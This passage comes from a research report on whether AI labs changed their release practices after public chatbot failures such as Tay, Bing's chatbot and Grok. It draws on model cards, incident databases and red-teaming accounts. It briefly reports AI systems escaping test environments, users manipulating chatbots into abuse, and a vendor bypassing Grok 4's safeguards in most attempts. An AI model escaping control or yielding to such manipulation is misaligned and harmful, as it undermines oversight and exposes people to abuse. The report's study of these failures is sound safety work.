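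A launch rule that named Tay would also be good evidence, for example one that required testers to try the methods of Tay's attackers on any chatbot before its release. A research proposal from 2016 or 2017 that gave Tay as its reason would help too, because it would have been written before the work was done rather than afterwards to introduce the results. DeepMind's researchers stated their motive explicitly enough that Tay probably did shape how they thought about the problem. Tay plausibly helped make hostile users a respectable subject of research for Facebook's papers, but the researchers had enough other reasons that they might have done the same work without it.

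### What red-teaming had become by 2026

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. It had built software to automate some of the attacks because there were too many products to test by hand. The team only finds problems, and the people who make each product are responsible for fixing them.

Microsoft's staff now look for far more than offensive text. In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether a model could persuade people to fall for a scam. Siva Kumar wrote in a 2025 SC Media column that the team also checks whether models could help someone make biological weapons, and whether they might harm users who turn to them in distress. The team included psychologists and biological weapons specialists, and its members spoke 17 languages. By March 2026, the team was also concerned about AI systems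 that escape human control, according to Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*, a summary of a Fast Company article.

These accounts contain little about early failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the growth of the team's work to more capable models and to the number of AI products Microsoft was making. They mention Bing's chatbot as the start of a new era of products, but not its threats to users. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role*, a Google guide by Fabian and Crisp (2023), is likewise organised by type of attack. One of the six types is data poisoning, which is how Siva Kumar and colleagues had classified the attack on Tay.

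The case that public failures influenced labs is stronger for the period after ChatGPT. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) observes that companies were forming safety and red-teaming groups while users were posting models' strange and harmful answers on social media. The pressure may have come from thousands of small embarrassments rather than one famous disaster. But the companies were also investing enormous sums in AI during those years, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the embarrassments mattered.

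Siva Kumar's column describes the kind of people who attacked Tay, but as a recent problem. He wrote that when his team got access to GPT-4, before ChatGPT's release, the team's existing tools and methods no longer worked and it had to start again. Besides professional hackers and hostile governments, it now faced malicious adults with little technical skill and "literally kids with a creative potty mouth". People like these had attacked Tay in 2016. If Siva Kumar had founded the team in 2018 because of them, he would hardly have thought of them as new.

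## Do model cards name earlier failures?

A red team's findings usually stay inside the company, but some become public through model cards and system cards. These documents are therefore a natural place to look for the failures that a lab learned from. Model cards began partly as a response to public failures, but mainly those of face recognition and similar tools, not chatbots. Of four release documents from 2022 and 2023, only Meta's report on BlenderBot 3 was found to name an earlier chatbot failure, and it attributes the rules on access to sources other than that failure.

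### Where model cards came from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every trained model they release. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google, including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, whose later departures made language models a sensitive subject there.

Mitchell and colleagues worried that people choosing a model had no way to tell who it would fail. Researchers had found systematic bias in commercial face recognition, criminal justice tools and programs that detect abusive comments. In each case, the errors came to light only after the systems were in use and the people they harmed had spoken up. In the paper's main example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that commercial systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers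 then showed that commercial systems like these made far more errors on some groups, such as darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 2009 YouTube video called "HP computers are racist".

Public embarrassment therefore helped produce this practice. But the paper names no chatbot, although Tay had failed two and a half years earlier and one of the paper's two sample cards was for a program that reads text.

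The remedy also fits face recognition much better than it fits Tay. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report errors separately for each group of people, and for combinations such as older women, because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose a face detector misses the face in 1% of 900 photographs of lighter-skinned people and in 30% of 100 photographs of darker-skinned people. It misses 9 + 30 = 39 faces out of 1,000, so the developer can truthfully advertise an error rate of 3.9%.

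Breaking down Tay's results in this way would not have revealed the "repeat after me" problem. "Adversarial testing" might have, but Mitchell and colleagues mention it only at the end, as one of several tools that developers could use alongside model cards.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card that documents an earlier fault in the product it describes. The product is Perspective, a tool that scores how "toxic" a comment seems, and the card gives results for the first and fifth versions. The first did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already found. The fifth did much better, after the developers had worked on the problem. The fact that users had noticed the fault appears only in the body of the paper, so someone who saw only the card would learn that the tool had improved but not that anyone had complained.

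OpenAI's *GPT-2 model card* (2019) begins by crediting Mitchell and colleagues as its inspiration, and a version existed by August of that year, seven months after they presented their paper at a conference. This is unusually direct evidence of where a lab got a release practice. The paper responded to bias in face recognition and other tools, not to a chatbot failure.

### Which failures two labs' documents name

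The table compares documents for three models from Meta and one from OpenAI. This small comparison covers different amounts of each document, so an answer of "none" applies only to the part listed.

| System and date | Part compared | Tests for harm | Access | Earlier public failure named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, May 2022 | Main text, datasheet and model card | Hate speech, stereotypes, toxic text, unsafe replies | Researchers, by application | None |
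| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Technical report | Unsafe replies, bias, users' complaints | Largest model by application; demo for US adults | Tay |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Account of tests for bias and toxicity | Toxic text, stereotypes | Researchers, by application | None |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Abstract of the system card | Summary only | OpenAI's products and interface | None |

BlenderBot 3 is the most informative case because its report names Tay and also gives reasons for the release plan. Shuster and colleagues mention Tay as a warning about hostile users, but they cite other work when they explain who may have the model. They restricted the largest version most because they expected larger models to be easier to misuse, citing the 2019 report on releasing GPT-2. They took the application process from OPT-175B. They cite OpenAI's 2022 account of what it had learned from GPT-3 to explain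 why a public demo may be the best test of safety.

Tay therefore seems to have influenced how Meta planned to retrain BlenderBot 3, and OpenAI's releases seem to have influenced who could use it. Checking only whether the report mentions Tay would miss this difference.

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) openly describe OPT-175B's faults but name no earlier incident. They found that it produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did, and they called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". They used none of the known methods for reducing such output because their main aim was to reproduce GPT-3. They limited access so that researchers could study the model's weaknesses before companies built products on models like it.

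Zhang and colleagues also say they followed recommendations from the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations. After the first GPT-2 release, the Partnership held a dinner with OpenAI to discuss what researchers should publish, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. This is another sign that Meta's access rules were influenced more by the argument over GPT-2 than by Tay.

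Tay could still have influenced OPT-175B indirectly. Zhang and colleagues tested the model with tools from the 2021 paper by Dinan and colleagues, who had named one kind of chatbot fault the "Instigator (Tay) effect". Shuster and colleagues went further and used that paper's framework to decide how to release BlenderBot 3. A document can leave out a failure and still rely on work by people who had it in mind. These citations make it hard to rule out Tay's influence, but they also show how much that influence had weakened.

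*LLaMA* (2023) introduces its tests by citing academic studies of biased and toxic text. Meta published it three months after closing Galactica's demo, so it could have cited a recent failure of its own. OpenAI could have cited a more awkward one, since Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, had threatened users in February 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) appeared a month later with the system card attached. In the card's abstract, OpenAI warns of "convincing text that is subtly false" and of "risky emergent behaviors", but does not mention Bing. This omission is very weak evidence, because an abstract is a poor place to look for a particular incident.

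The comparison ends in March 2023, so it can't show whether labs have since begun to name failures in the much longer documents they now publish.

### How complete are model cards?

Larger studies have examined what model cards contain, but not whether they mention past failures. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), by researchers at Stanford University and Hugging Face, analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models. Most heavily downloaded models had a card, but the cards varied widely in how much they revealed.

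The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Adding a card was moderately correlated with a rise in weekly downloads, which gives developers a reason unrelated to failures to write cards. Mitchell and colleagues had suggested the same incentive in 2018, arguing that better-informed users could choose the model that suited them.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% described the model's design, how it was evaluated and the computing power it needed. Only about 60% listed unsuitable uses, and about 20% discussed how to interpret what the model was doing. Warnings about unsuitable uses might be among the most common entries if cards had spread mainly because developers had learned from failures, but most models on Hugging Face are not chatbots and have never caused a scandal, so their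 developers may have had little to warn about.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that develop large general-purpose models out of 100 for how much they disclose about building and releasing them. It does not score individual model cards. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers asked 23 companies to take part. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers prepared six more. The average score was 40.69, which the researchers called generally poor. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and Writer and AI21 Labs also did well.

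None of these three companies appears in this report's list of public chatbot failures. Meta and Microsoft do, and OpenAI was involved in AI Dungeon's trouble, yet none of them stands out for transparency as IBM does. This counts against the idea that a company must suffer a failure before it will document its models properly. A likelier explanation is that IBM, Writer and AI21 sell mostly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying. Three companies are too few to establish that, and a failure might still push a company to disclose more.

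The index began in 2023 to measure whether companies become more or less open over time. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) announced that later editions would adjust the indicators as the technology changed, and the team designed a new set for 2025. A change in the average score between editions therefore reflects changes in both the companies and the indicators. IBM's record score at least shows that a company could meet nearly all of the 2025 standards. The low average suggests that most companies chose not to, or had less to report.

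### Reasons a card might not name a failure

The simplest reason a model card might not name an earlier failure is that the template doesn't require it. The template, proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, has nine sections, including intended use, test results and ethical considerations. Developers are supposed to explain how a version differs from earlier ones, partly so that users can match known bugs to the right version, but they don't have to list past incidents. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the template also lacks a dedicated place for safety tests and risk assessments. A developer could fill in every section conscientiously and leave out a well-known failure without hiding anything.

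A company might also leave out an earlier failure on purpose. Lawyers may remove a sentence that admits the company knew about a danger, because someone suing the company could quote it. Marketers may not want a new product's documents to remind customers of an old embarrassment. Both explanations are plausible, but a finished card doesn't show what someone deleted from a draft. GPT-2's card has a public edit history, but it records only changes OpenAI made after publication, such as a November 2019 update that added nine lines and removed four.

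Some lessons belong in internal rules. If Microsoft had told its testers to check every new chatbot for Tay's weaknesses, the rule would have worked just as well without customers knowing about it. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies would keep some information private, and wrote that a model card should not force them to reveal "proprietary training techniques".

If a model card doesn't mention Tay, the lab may never have thought about it, or its lawyers may have removed every reference to it. Because the omission is likely in either case, it should hardly change our estimate of whether the failure mattered. A card that named a failure and described a resulting change would be much more useful.

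### Better documents and better conduct

A more detailed model card is good evidence that a lab now discloses more, but weaker evidence that the lab has become more careful, because it may already have been running the same tests without publishing them.

Microsoft published no model card for its chatbot Tay in 2016, since nobody had yet proposed them. A model card could have listed the tests and filters that Peter Lee described after the failure, which would have made Tay look carefully prepared. The public learned about the tests only because they had failed to prevent a scandal.

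Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it. They thought it unlikely that any standard format could soon prevent misleading results.

Even honest results can be hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues reported that 56.7% of OPT-175B's replies were unsafe in a test that used offensive messages. Three months later, Shuster and colleagues ran the same tests on the model and reported 38.9% or 28.3%, depending on whether they first gave it examples to follow. Both teams also tested the original BlenderBot and got almost the same result, 25.0% and 26.1%, so the difference for OPT-175B probably came from how each team prompted it. If these figures had come from successive models, a reader could have mistaken a change in prompting for an improvement in safety.

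Publishing a bad result does not mean the lab acted on it, either. Before adding filters, Shuster and colleagues found that the largest BlenderBot 3 gave unsafe replies to 27.8% of messages designed to provoke it subtly, compared with 16.1% for the original BlenderBot. They reported this in the same document that cites Tay. Meta launched the demo anyway, relying on its filters, and the researchers acknowledged that users could still get past them.

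The access plan is the part of a release document that outsiders can check most easily, because people know whether they were let in. For example, OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 to a small group of trusted users in April 2022. In May, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. At 1,000 a week, it would have taken more than 14 years to admit 750,000 people, the number who used the chatbot Lee Luda in its first month. OpenAI opened a wider trial in July.

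This was a more cautious start than GPT-3 had. OpenAI had let selected companies use GPT-3 commercially while researchers were still studying its biases. In 2021 a journalist asked Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, whether that made sense. Agarwal replied that commercial use and research had so far happened in parallel and "maybe that should change for future models", according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Her answer shows that someone at OpenAI was reconsidering the order of testing and release before DALL·E 2. However, she gave it in an interview, not a model card, in response to criticism of GPT-3's release, and the quoted exchange does not mention a chatbot scandal.

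## What can incident databases show about companies' responses?

Agarwal was talking about one company. Incident databases hold thousands of cases, but they are a limited guide to what companies usually do after a failure. They show reasonably well what journalists reported in the first days after an incident. They can't show whether a failure changed a company's later releases, because they collect failures rather than releases and seldom follow a company after news coverage ends.

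### How a failure gets into a database

US law requires the aviation industry to report its accidents to the government. The people who built the AI Incident Database had no such reports. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, they used cases with enough "notoriety" for the press or researchers to have covered them.

The database began taking submissions in 2019, three years after Tay. To fill in the earlier years, a research assistant searched Google for key words taken from links that two other people had collected, and read the promising results on the first three pages. A failure from 2016 therefore entered the database if someone remembered it or if it was famous enough to rank high in a search years later.

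A second collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. Volunteers now maintain it as a public resource. It also had to add Tay retroactively, and its original focus on reputation would naturally have led it to start with incidents that embarrassed someone.

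The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, launched its own AI Incidents Monitor in 2023. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a mostly automated process. A news service groups articles about the same event. Language models then discard irrelevant events, sort the rest into actual and potential harms, and summarise each event from three of its articles. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

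The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, to capture the peak of coverage. Later articles are likely to become a separate event. Under that rule, a record of Tay would have included Microsoft's apology two days after launch. It would have missed Tay's accidental return a week after launch and Zo, the more cautious chatbot Microsoft released that December.

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors, who can attach new reports to an old case at any time. But the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) makes notes on later developments optional and limits the description to about 500 characters. None of the fields it describes covers how the company released its systems before or after the incident.

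Incident databases' rules are sensible for cataloguing harm, but they also exclude some of the best evidence that a company has learned something. A fault that a company catches in testing does not normally count as an incident. Nor does a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because its safeguard worked. By the same reasoning, the databases would leave out a chatbot whose filter stops it from posting the kind of vile replies that Tay did.

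### Tay's record

Tay is Incident 6 in the AI Incident Database. The database numbers cases as it adds them, according to the Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, so Tay was among the first. The "Incident 628" that appears on some pages is "Incident 6" and "28 Reports" run together, and the database's *Taybot* page gives the two numbers separately further down. AIAAIC lists the same case as A045, so anyone who merges the two collections could count Tay twice.

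The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* page marks the Tay case as "Responded". Of the 28 reports, the only one labelled as Microsoft's response is Peter Lee's apology. Editors also attached articles about Tay's brief return and about Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, which refused to discuss whole subjects. Someone who only counted the database's codes would miss Zo's restrictions, because the codes describe only the fault and the harm.

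Even the codes for the fault are incomplete. The entry for the data Tay used lists only "Twitter users' input", although Microsoft also built Tay from public data and comedians' material. A researcher who relied on this entry would think only users could have corrupted Tay.

The record also doesn't show whether Tay influenced other companies. Apart from Tay itself, it lists only Microsoft and Twitter users. If a manager at Google read about Tay and postponed a launch, nothing in the database would connect that decision with Incident 6.

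### One article for each of 9,705 entries

The largest study of responses, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), combined 7,027 entries from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, with one news article per entry.

GPT-5-mini, a language model, listed the actions reported in each article as taken after the incident. It found none in 2,803 articles, and a formatting problem removed another nine, which left 6,893 entries. The model then labeled each entry with up to five of 32 kinds of response.

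Restrictions, such as a company disabling a feature or withdrawing a system, appeared in 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries, depending on the collection. Legal or regulatory action appeared in 33.5% to 44.6%, and denial or avoidance in 3.3% to 4.4%. The figure for legal or regulatory action is the least informative about companies' own conduct because it covers what courts, police and regulators did, including prosecutions of criminals who had used AI.

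Popchanovska and colleagues stress that their work "does not verify that an action was carried out", and they count an announced plan in the same way as a finished one. In one of their cases, the news site CNET told staff in January that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. An article from January would have recorded the promise to stop but not the reported plan to resume.

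Using a single article per incident is an even bigger limitation for studying later releases. For the AI Incident Database, the researchers used the first report linked to each incident. The first report listed for Tay is a story in The Drum, a marketing magazine, from the day after the launch. If the study used that story, its entry for Tay can't include the apology, which came the following day, or the later release of Zo.

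The percentages also exclude entries in which the model found no response. Denial or avoidance appeared in 288 entries, which is 4.2% of the classified ones but 3.0% of all 9,705. Neither figure is quite right, because some of the excluded entries did not describe an AI incident. The share excluded was 5% for the AI Incident Database, 18% for AIAAIC and 35% for the OECD's monitor. The monitor's share is probably higher because its automated collection brings in more articles that are loosely related or too early to mention a response, not because the companies it covers behave differently.

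The labels are fairly consistent. Although two people who labelled 300 entries chose exactly the same labels for only 81, the model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. But all three worked from the names of the labels without definitions, so they could agree on a wrong label.

Some entries are mislabeled. An entry about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely accused of killing his sons has a restriction label because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended a different AI tool. CNET's two entries have no such label, even though its owner had paused AI-written articles. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel out over thousands of entries, but they make it risky to rely on the labels to find out what any one company did.

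### How often companies changed or discontinued a system

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied fewer cases but used more text for each. They took all 1,060 complete AIAAIC entries from before December 2024 and identified ten kinds of response by analysing a random sample of 200 from the 671 incidents with some tangible follow-up. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to look for each kind in the summary and linked articles of all 1,060 entries.

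The most common response was a public statement by those responsible, in 541 incidents (51%). An AI system's design was changed in 112 (10.57%), and a system or feature was discontinued in 47 (4.43%).

| Reported response | Popchanovska and colleagues: share of entries with a reported response | Xiao and colleagues: share of all 1,060 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction or withdrawal | 19.5–25.2% | 4.43% discontinued; 11.42% removed content or recalled a product |
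| Legal action | 33.5–44.6%, including action by regulators | 16.6% began a legal case |
| Statement by those responsible | 3.3–4.4% denial or avoidance | 51.04% any statement, including apologies and denials |
| Design change | No single matching category | 10.57% |

The two studies report different figures mostly because they count different things. Popchanovska and colleagues leave out entries without a response, which raises every percentage, and they count both temporary and permanent restrictions. Neither set of figures measures the rate at which companies withdraw AI systems after a failure.

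The count of discontinued systems is also sensitive to small errors because the category is so rare. Xiao and colleagues compared the model's labels with people's for 200 incidents and found that it was right about actions 87% of the time. That average doesn't tell us how often it wrongly reports a discontinuation. Suppose only 26 systems had really been discontinued, and the model found all of them but also wrongly flagged 2% of the other 1,034 incidents. It would report:

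26 + (0.02 × 1,034) ≈ 47

Nearly half of the 47 would then be mistakes. The 2% is a guess, and the model may also have missed real cases, so the true number of cases could be lower or higher.

The researchers give Tay as one example of a discontinued system. They write that Microsoft shut it down "despite multiple attempts at remediation", which makes the process sound longer than it was. The label "discontinued" is correct, but it doesn't show that Microsoft soon released another chatbot, Zo. The researchers acknowledge that a company may bring back similar features in a modified form.

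A company can change a product's design without changing how it releases products. LinkedIn, for example, altered a name-guessing algorithm to reduce gender bias. That repaired the product but may not have affected who would get the next product first, or after which tests.

The study's closest category to a new release rule is a change in law or policy, which appeared in 79 incidents. AI companies contributed to 29 of these changes, less than 3% of all incidents in the study. In one, the AI video company Synthesia responded to a defamatory video by letting only verified business customers create some kinds of content. A change like this is relevant to the question about chatbots, but the 29 also include less relevant ones, such as TikTok translating its privacy policy into Dutch.

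### The contrast with aviation

The AI Incident Database's founders hoped that developers would learn from one another's mistakes, as airlines do. In 2023 its editors began tagging companies' responses, partly to obtain the technical details that news stories lack. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, checked how well this had worked. Of the 962 incidents in the database on 10 March 2025, they found tagged responses for 48, in 163 reports.

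Only five of the 163 were official statements that a developer or deployer volunteered. Most of the others recorded what victims, campaigners or lawmakers did, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist. No company seemed to have sent any of them directly to the database.

Microsoft's apology for Tay was one of the five. Richards and colleagues judged that in all five, the company said it intended to learn but did not say what it was learning or would do differently. That is a little harsh on Lee, who did say that the team had missed one kind of attack. But he did not explain what the weakness was or how Microsoft would fix it, so another developer could not have learned much from the apology.

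They also object to how Microsoft justified the launch. Lee wrote that after the user studies, Twitter was "the logical place for us to engage with a massive group of users". Wanting to test with more people is a good reason to widen the audience gradually, but not to go straight to a massive group.

Aviation databases contain much more because specialist teams investigate each accident at length. Richards and colleagues mention one AI case that was investigated in similar depth, the first pedestrian death in a crash with an autonomous vehicle. A researcher, Carl Macrae, identified 24 organisational and technological sources of risk in it. He could do so because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings.

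Among the chatbots, Lee Luda comes closest, because South Korea's privacy commission investigated it. But the commission was looking for breaches of privacy law, so it had no reason to ask whether Scatter Lab's pilot had tested for the right things.

### Unreported responses and quiet releases

Companies make many of their fixes in private, such as retraining models, adding tests and rewriting internal rules. Newspapers are far more likely to cover a lawsuit. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore expect their data to overstate legal and financial responses and understate technical ones. They think the data also understates avoidance, since a company that says nothing rarely makes the news.

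The responses that matter most here can also take years. Scatter Lab relaunched Luda 21 months after suspending it, and Microsoft opened its Office of Responsible AI about three years after Tay. A study based on articles published soon after each incident would miss both.

Changes in the number of incidents are just as hard to interpret. In the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, coverage of some themes grows as a share of the total while coverage of others declines or comes and goes. Fewer stories about abusive chatbots might mean that companies have prevented the abuse or that journalists have lost interest.

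Counts of reports are even less reliable. One frequent contributor to the AI Incident Database told Richards and colleagues about searching for articles on an incident until new articles added no information or time ran out. Tay's 28 reports are therefore a poor measure even of how famous it was.

The most serious gap in incident databases is that they don't record how many releases went well. Aviation safety can be measured because people know how much flying there is. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Nobody keeps an equivalent count for chatbots.

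Suppose a company launched four chatbots before adopting a new test, and two failed in public. After adopting it, the company launched 40, and four failed. An incident database would show that failures had doubled from two to four, even though the failure rate had fallen from 50% to 10%. If a company stopped launching chatbots, the database would show no failures from new chatbots, whether the company had learned to test them or had given up.

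### What a better database would record

To show whether failures changed release practices, a database would need an entry for every public release, including those where nothing went wrong. It would also need the same details for the releases that followed. The table shows how much of this is known for Tay.

| What to record | What it would reveal | What is known for Tay |
|---|---|---|
| Every chatbot the company released | The rate of failure | A partial list: XiaoIce, Rinna, Tay and Zo |
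| Who got access, and in what order | Whether the company used staged release | Tay went straight to all of Twitter; Zo started on Kik |
| Tests required before launch, and who could stop it | Whether there was a rule or only a habit | Lee described the tests afterwards, but not a rule |
| Each later change, with its date and stated reason | Whether the company connected the change with the failure | Nadella and Scott credited Tay in general terms |
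| Proof that the company made the change | Whether it kept its promise | Reporters tested Zo's refusals |
| Launches that the company delayed or cancelled | Caution that leaves no incident | Nothing |

The database would need the same information about companies that had no public failure. Its maintainers would also have to check each company again at set times, perhaps after one year and then after three, instead of waiting for another news story.

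Companies are unlikely to supply all this voluntarily. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, distinguishes mandatory reports, voluntary reports, and reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. The three collections depend mainly on the last kind. Mandatory reporting would add failures that the press missed, but a rule that covered only incidents would still leave out releases that had no incidents and releases that were cancelled.

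The records would also have to begin before the failure, since Microsoft described its precautions for Tay only once they had failed.

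## Have the same failures returned in later releases?

Even without such records, we can check for one sign that labs learned from public failures, which is that the same kind of failure should have become rarer, milder or quicker to correct. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, repeated the failure that made Tay famous by posting antisemitic messages on the same social network. This failure was about as bad as Tay's and took about as long to stop. But Tay was Microsoft's chatbot, so the repeat is better evidence of whether companies learn from each other than of whether they learn from their own mistakes. Nobody has the figures to say whether such failures have become rarer.

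### Rarer, milder or quicker

More than a billion people now use AI, so the number of failures could rise even if chatbots became much safer. ChatGPT alone had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them got ten replies a week and one reply in a million was vile, ChatGPT would produce 5,000 vile replies a week. That is about 50 times as many as Tay would have posted in total at Alex Lebrun's rate of one in a thousand, even though ChatGPT would be a thousand times safer per reply.

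Failures per release are also hard to calculate because companies now update their chatbots often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in the year after the model launched. Each update could have gone wrong, whereas Microsoft launched Tay only once.

A fair count would also have to separate different faults at the same company. *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes an error at Meta that October. Meta's automated defences took down the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, because an AI tool was reading posts in sudden bursts that looked like bot traffic. Meta admitted the mistake, but no chatbot had made it, so it isn't evidence of whether the faults of Galactica or BlenderBot 3 have returned.

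Severity is partly a matter of judgement, and AI systems that can take actions can do new kinds of damage. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported AI systems escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These escapes are more worrying than an offensive tweet, but they are a different kind of failure.

The speed of correction is easier to measure.

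| System | Where people saw the fault | Time from launch or update to first restriction or fix |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Public posts | About 16 hours |
| Lee Luda, 2020–21 | Private chats | 19 days |
| Galactica, 2022 | Public demo | Two days |
| Bing's chatbot, 2023 | Private chats | Ten days |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Private chats | About three days |
| Grok update, 2025 | Public posts | About 16 hours |

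The delay did not shorten steadily across these six cases. It seems to depend more on how visible the fault was. Everyone could see what Tay and Grok were posting, while the makers of Lee Luda and Bing's chatbot had to wait for users to complain or share their conversations. Among the cases where conversations were private, the delay did get shorter over time, but there are only three of them.

### Grok repeats Tay

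Grok answers people in public on X. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some of the code behind it. Over the next 16 hours Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI and Musk gave several explanations within a week. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which let people manipulate it. The Grok team later said that the change had accidentally brought back old instructions affecting how the chatbot interpreted users' posts, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. He said there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model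 level", meaning in the language model underneath. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes the post.

All three explanations could be true, but they call for different fixes. Old instructions might have made Grok go along with hostile users, and it might also have learned the abuse in training. xAI deleted the old code and said it had restructured the whole system. Those changes would not remove anything the model had learned. Musk said the next foundation model should be much better. As with Tay, outsiders can't tell how much of the abuse came from users and how much from the training data.

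xAI also said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", in a statement carried by Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). This suggests that any earlier check on Grok's replies was weak or missing. Meta had put such a check on BlenderBot 3 three years before.

Holistic AI, a company that helps businesses test their AI, argued that red-teaming could have prevented the failure. It tried 100 prompts on Grok 4 and reported that about 90% of its attempts to get around the model's safeguards worked, according to SiliconANGLE's *Holistic AI report* (2025). The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it tested a model that came out days after the antisemitic posts. Still, the result suggests that the new model was also easy to misuse. If a change to the code caused the failure, testing the model once before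 launch would not have caught it, and xAI would have had to repeat the tests after every change.

### A newcomer or a slow learner?

xAI was founded in 2023, so it had no failure of its own from Tay's time to learn from. This matters for the recurrence test. Imagine an industry in which every company has one such failure and never repeats it. If two new companies enter each year, the public will see two failures a year indefinitely, although every company has learned perfectly from its own.

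A newcomer can still learn from other companies' failures, and Tay was one of the best known. Grok's behaviour is therefore evidence against the claim that the whole industry learned from Tay how to release a chatbot on a social network. It doesn't show whether Microsoft did.

In May 2025, Grok denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt and made the prompt public, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In July, by xAI's account, unintended instructions again reached Grok, and the company again published the prompt in response.

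This is the clearest case here of a company repeating much the same failure. The instructions got in by a different route this time, and two months is arguably a short time to rebuild a launch process, but the May failure should have prompted xAI to search for every way that instructions could reach Grok.

The companies with longer records mostly ran into new faults. Bing's chatbot threatened people in private, whereas Tay had abused them in public. Scatter Lab's later trouble was over how teenagers used its app, and no longer over whose messages it had used. This is mildly encouraging, but a company can avoid a repeat by luck. Suppose each launch has a one in five chance of a certain failure, and a company that has learned nothing launches five more chatbots. The chance that none of them fails in that way is:

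0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Five launches without the fault would be only about three times as likely for a company that had learned from the failure as for one that hadn't, even if learning removed the fault completely. Most companies in these cases have had fewer than five comparable launches.

### Would existing safeguards have caught these failures?

A company may learn from a failure and add a filter, but the filter may not work. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Giskard, which sells AI testing, tested filters on real cases. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources. They kept those in which a text chatbot could have harmed the organisation running it, the evidence was credible, and at least a large part of the conversation was public. That left 68 conversations, including one in which Tay said the Holocaust was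 "made up" and one in which BlenderBot falsely called a Dutch politician a terrorist.

Damage to reputation was the main harm to the organisation in 87% of the cases, partly because a failure had to become public to enter the collection. Organisations made no operational change in 69% of cases, patched the system in 19% and shut it down in 12%. The 69% includes minor complaints that caused no visible trouble, so it doesn't measure how often companies fail to learn.

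The researchers then ran ten moderation tools, programs that flag harmful text, on the 68 conversations. They also ran them on 68 corrected versions in which the chatbot behaved well, to see how often the tools raised false alarms. For comparison, they gave three general-purpose language models the same job. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) |
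|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

Of the ten tools, LLM Guard caught the most failures, but it also flagged just over half of the corrected conversations, which would make a chatbot nearly unusable. The paper gives the tool's false-positive rate as 40%, but that figure is the share of its alarms that were false.

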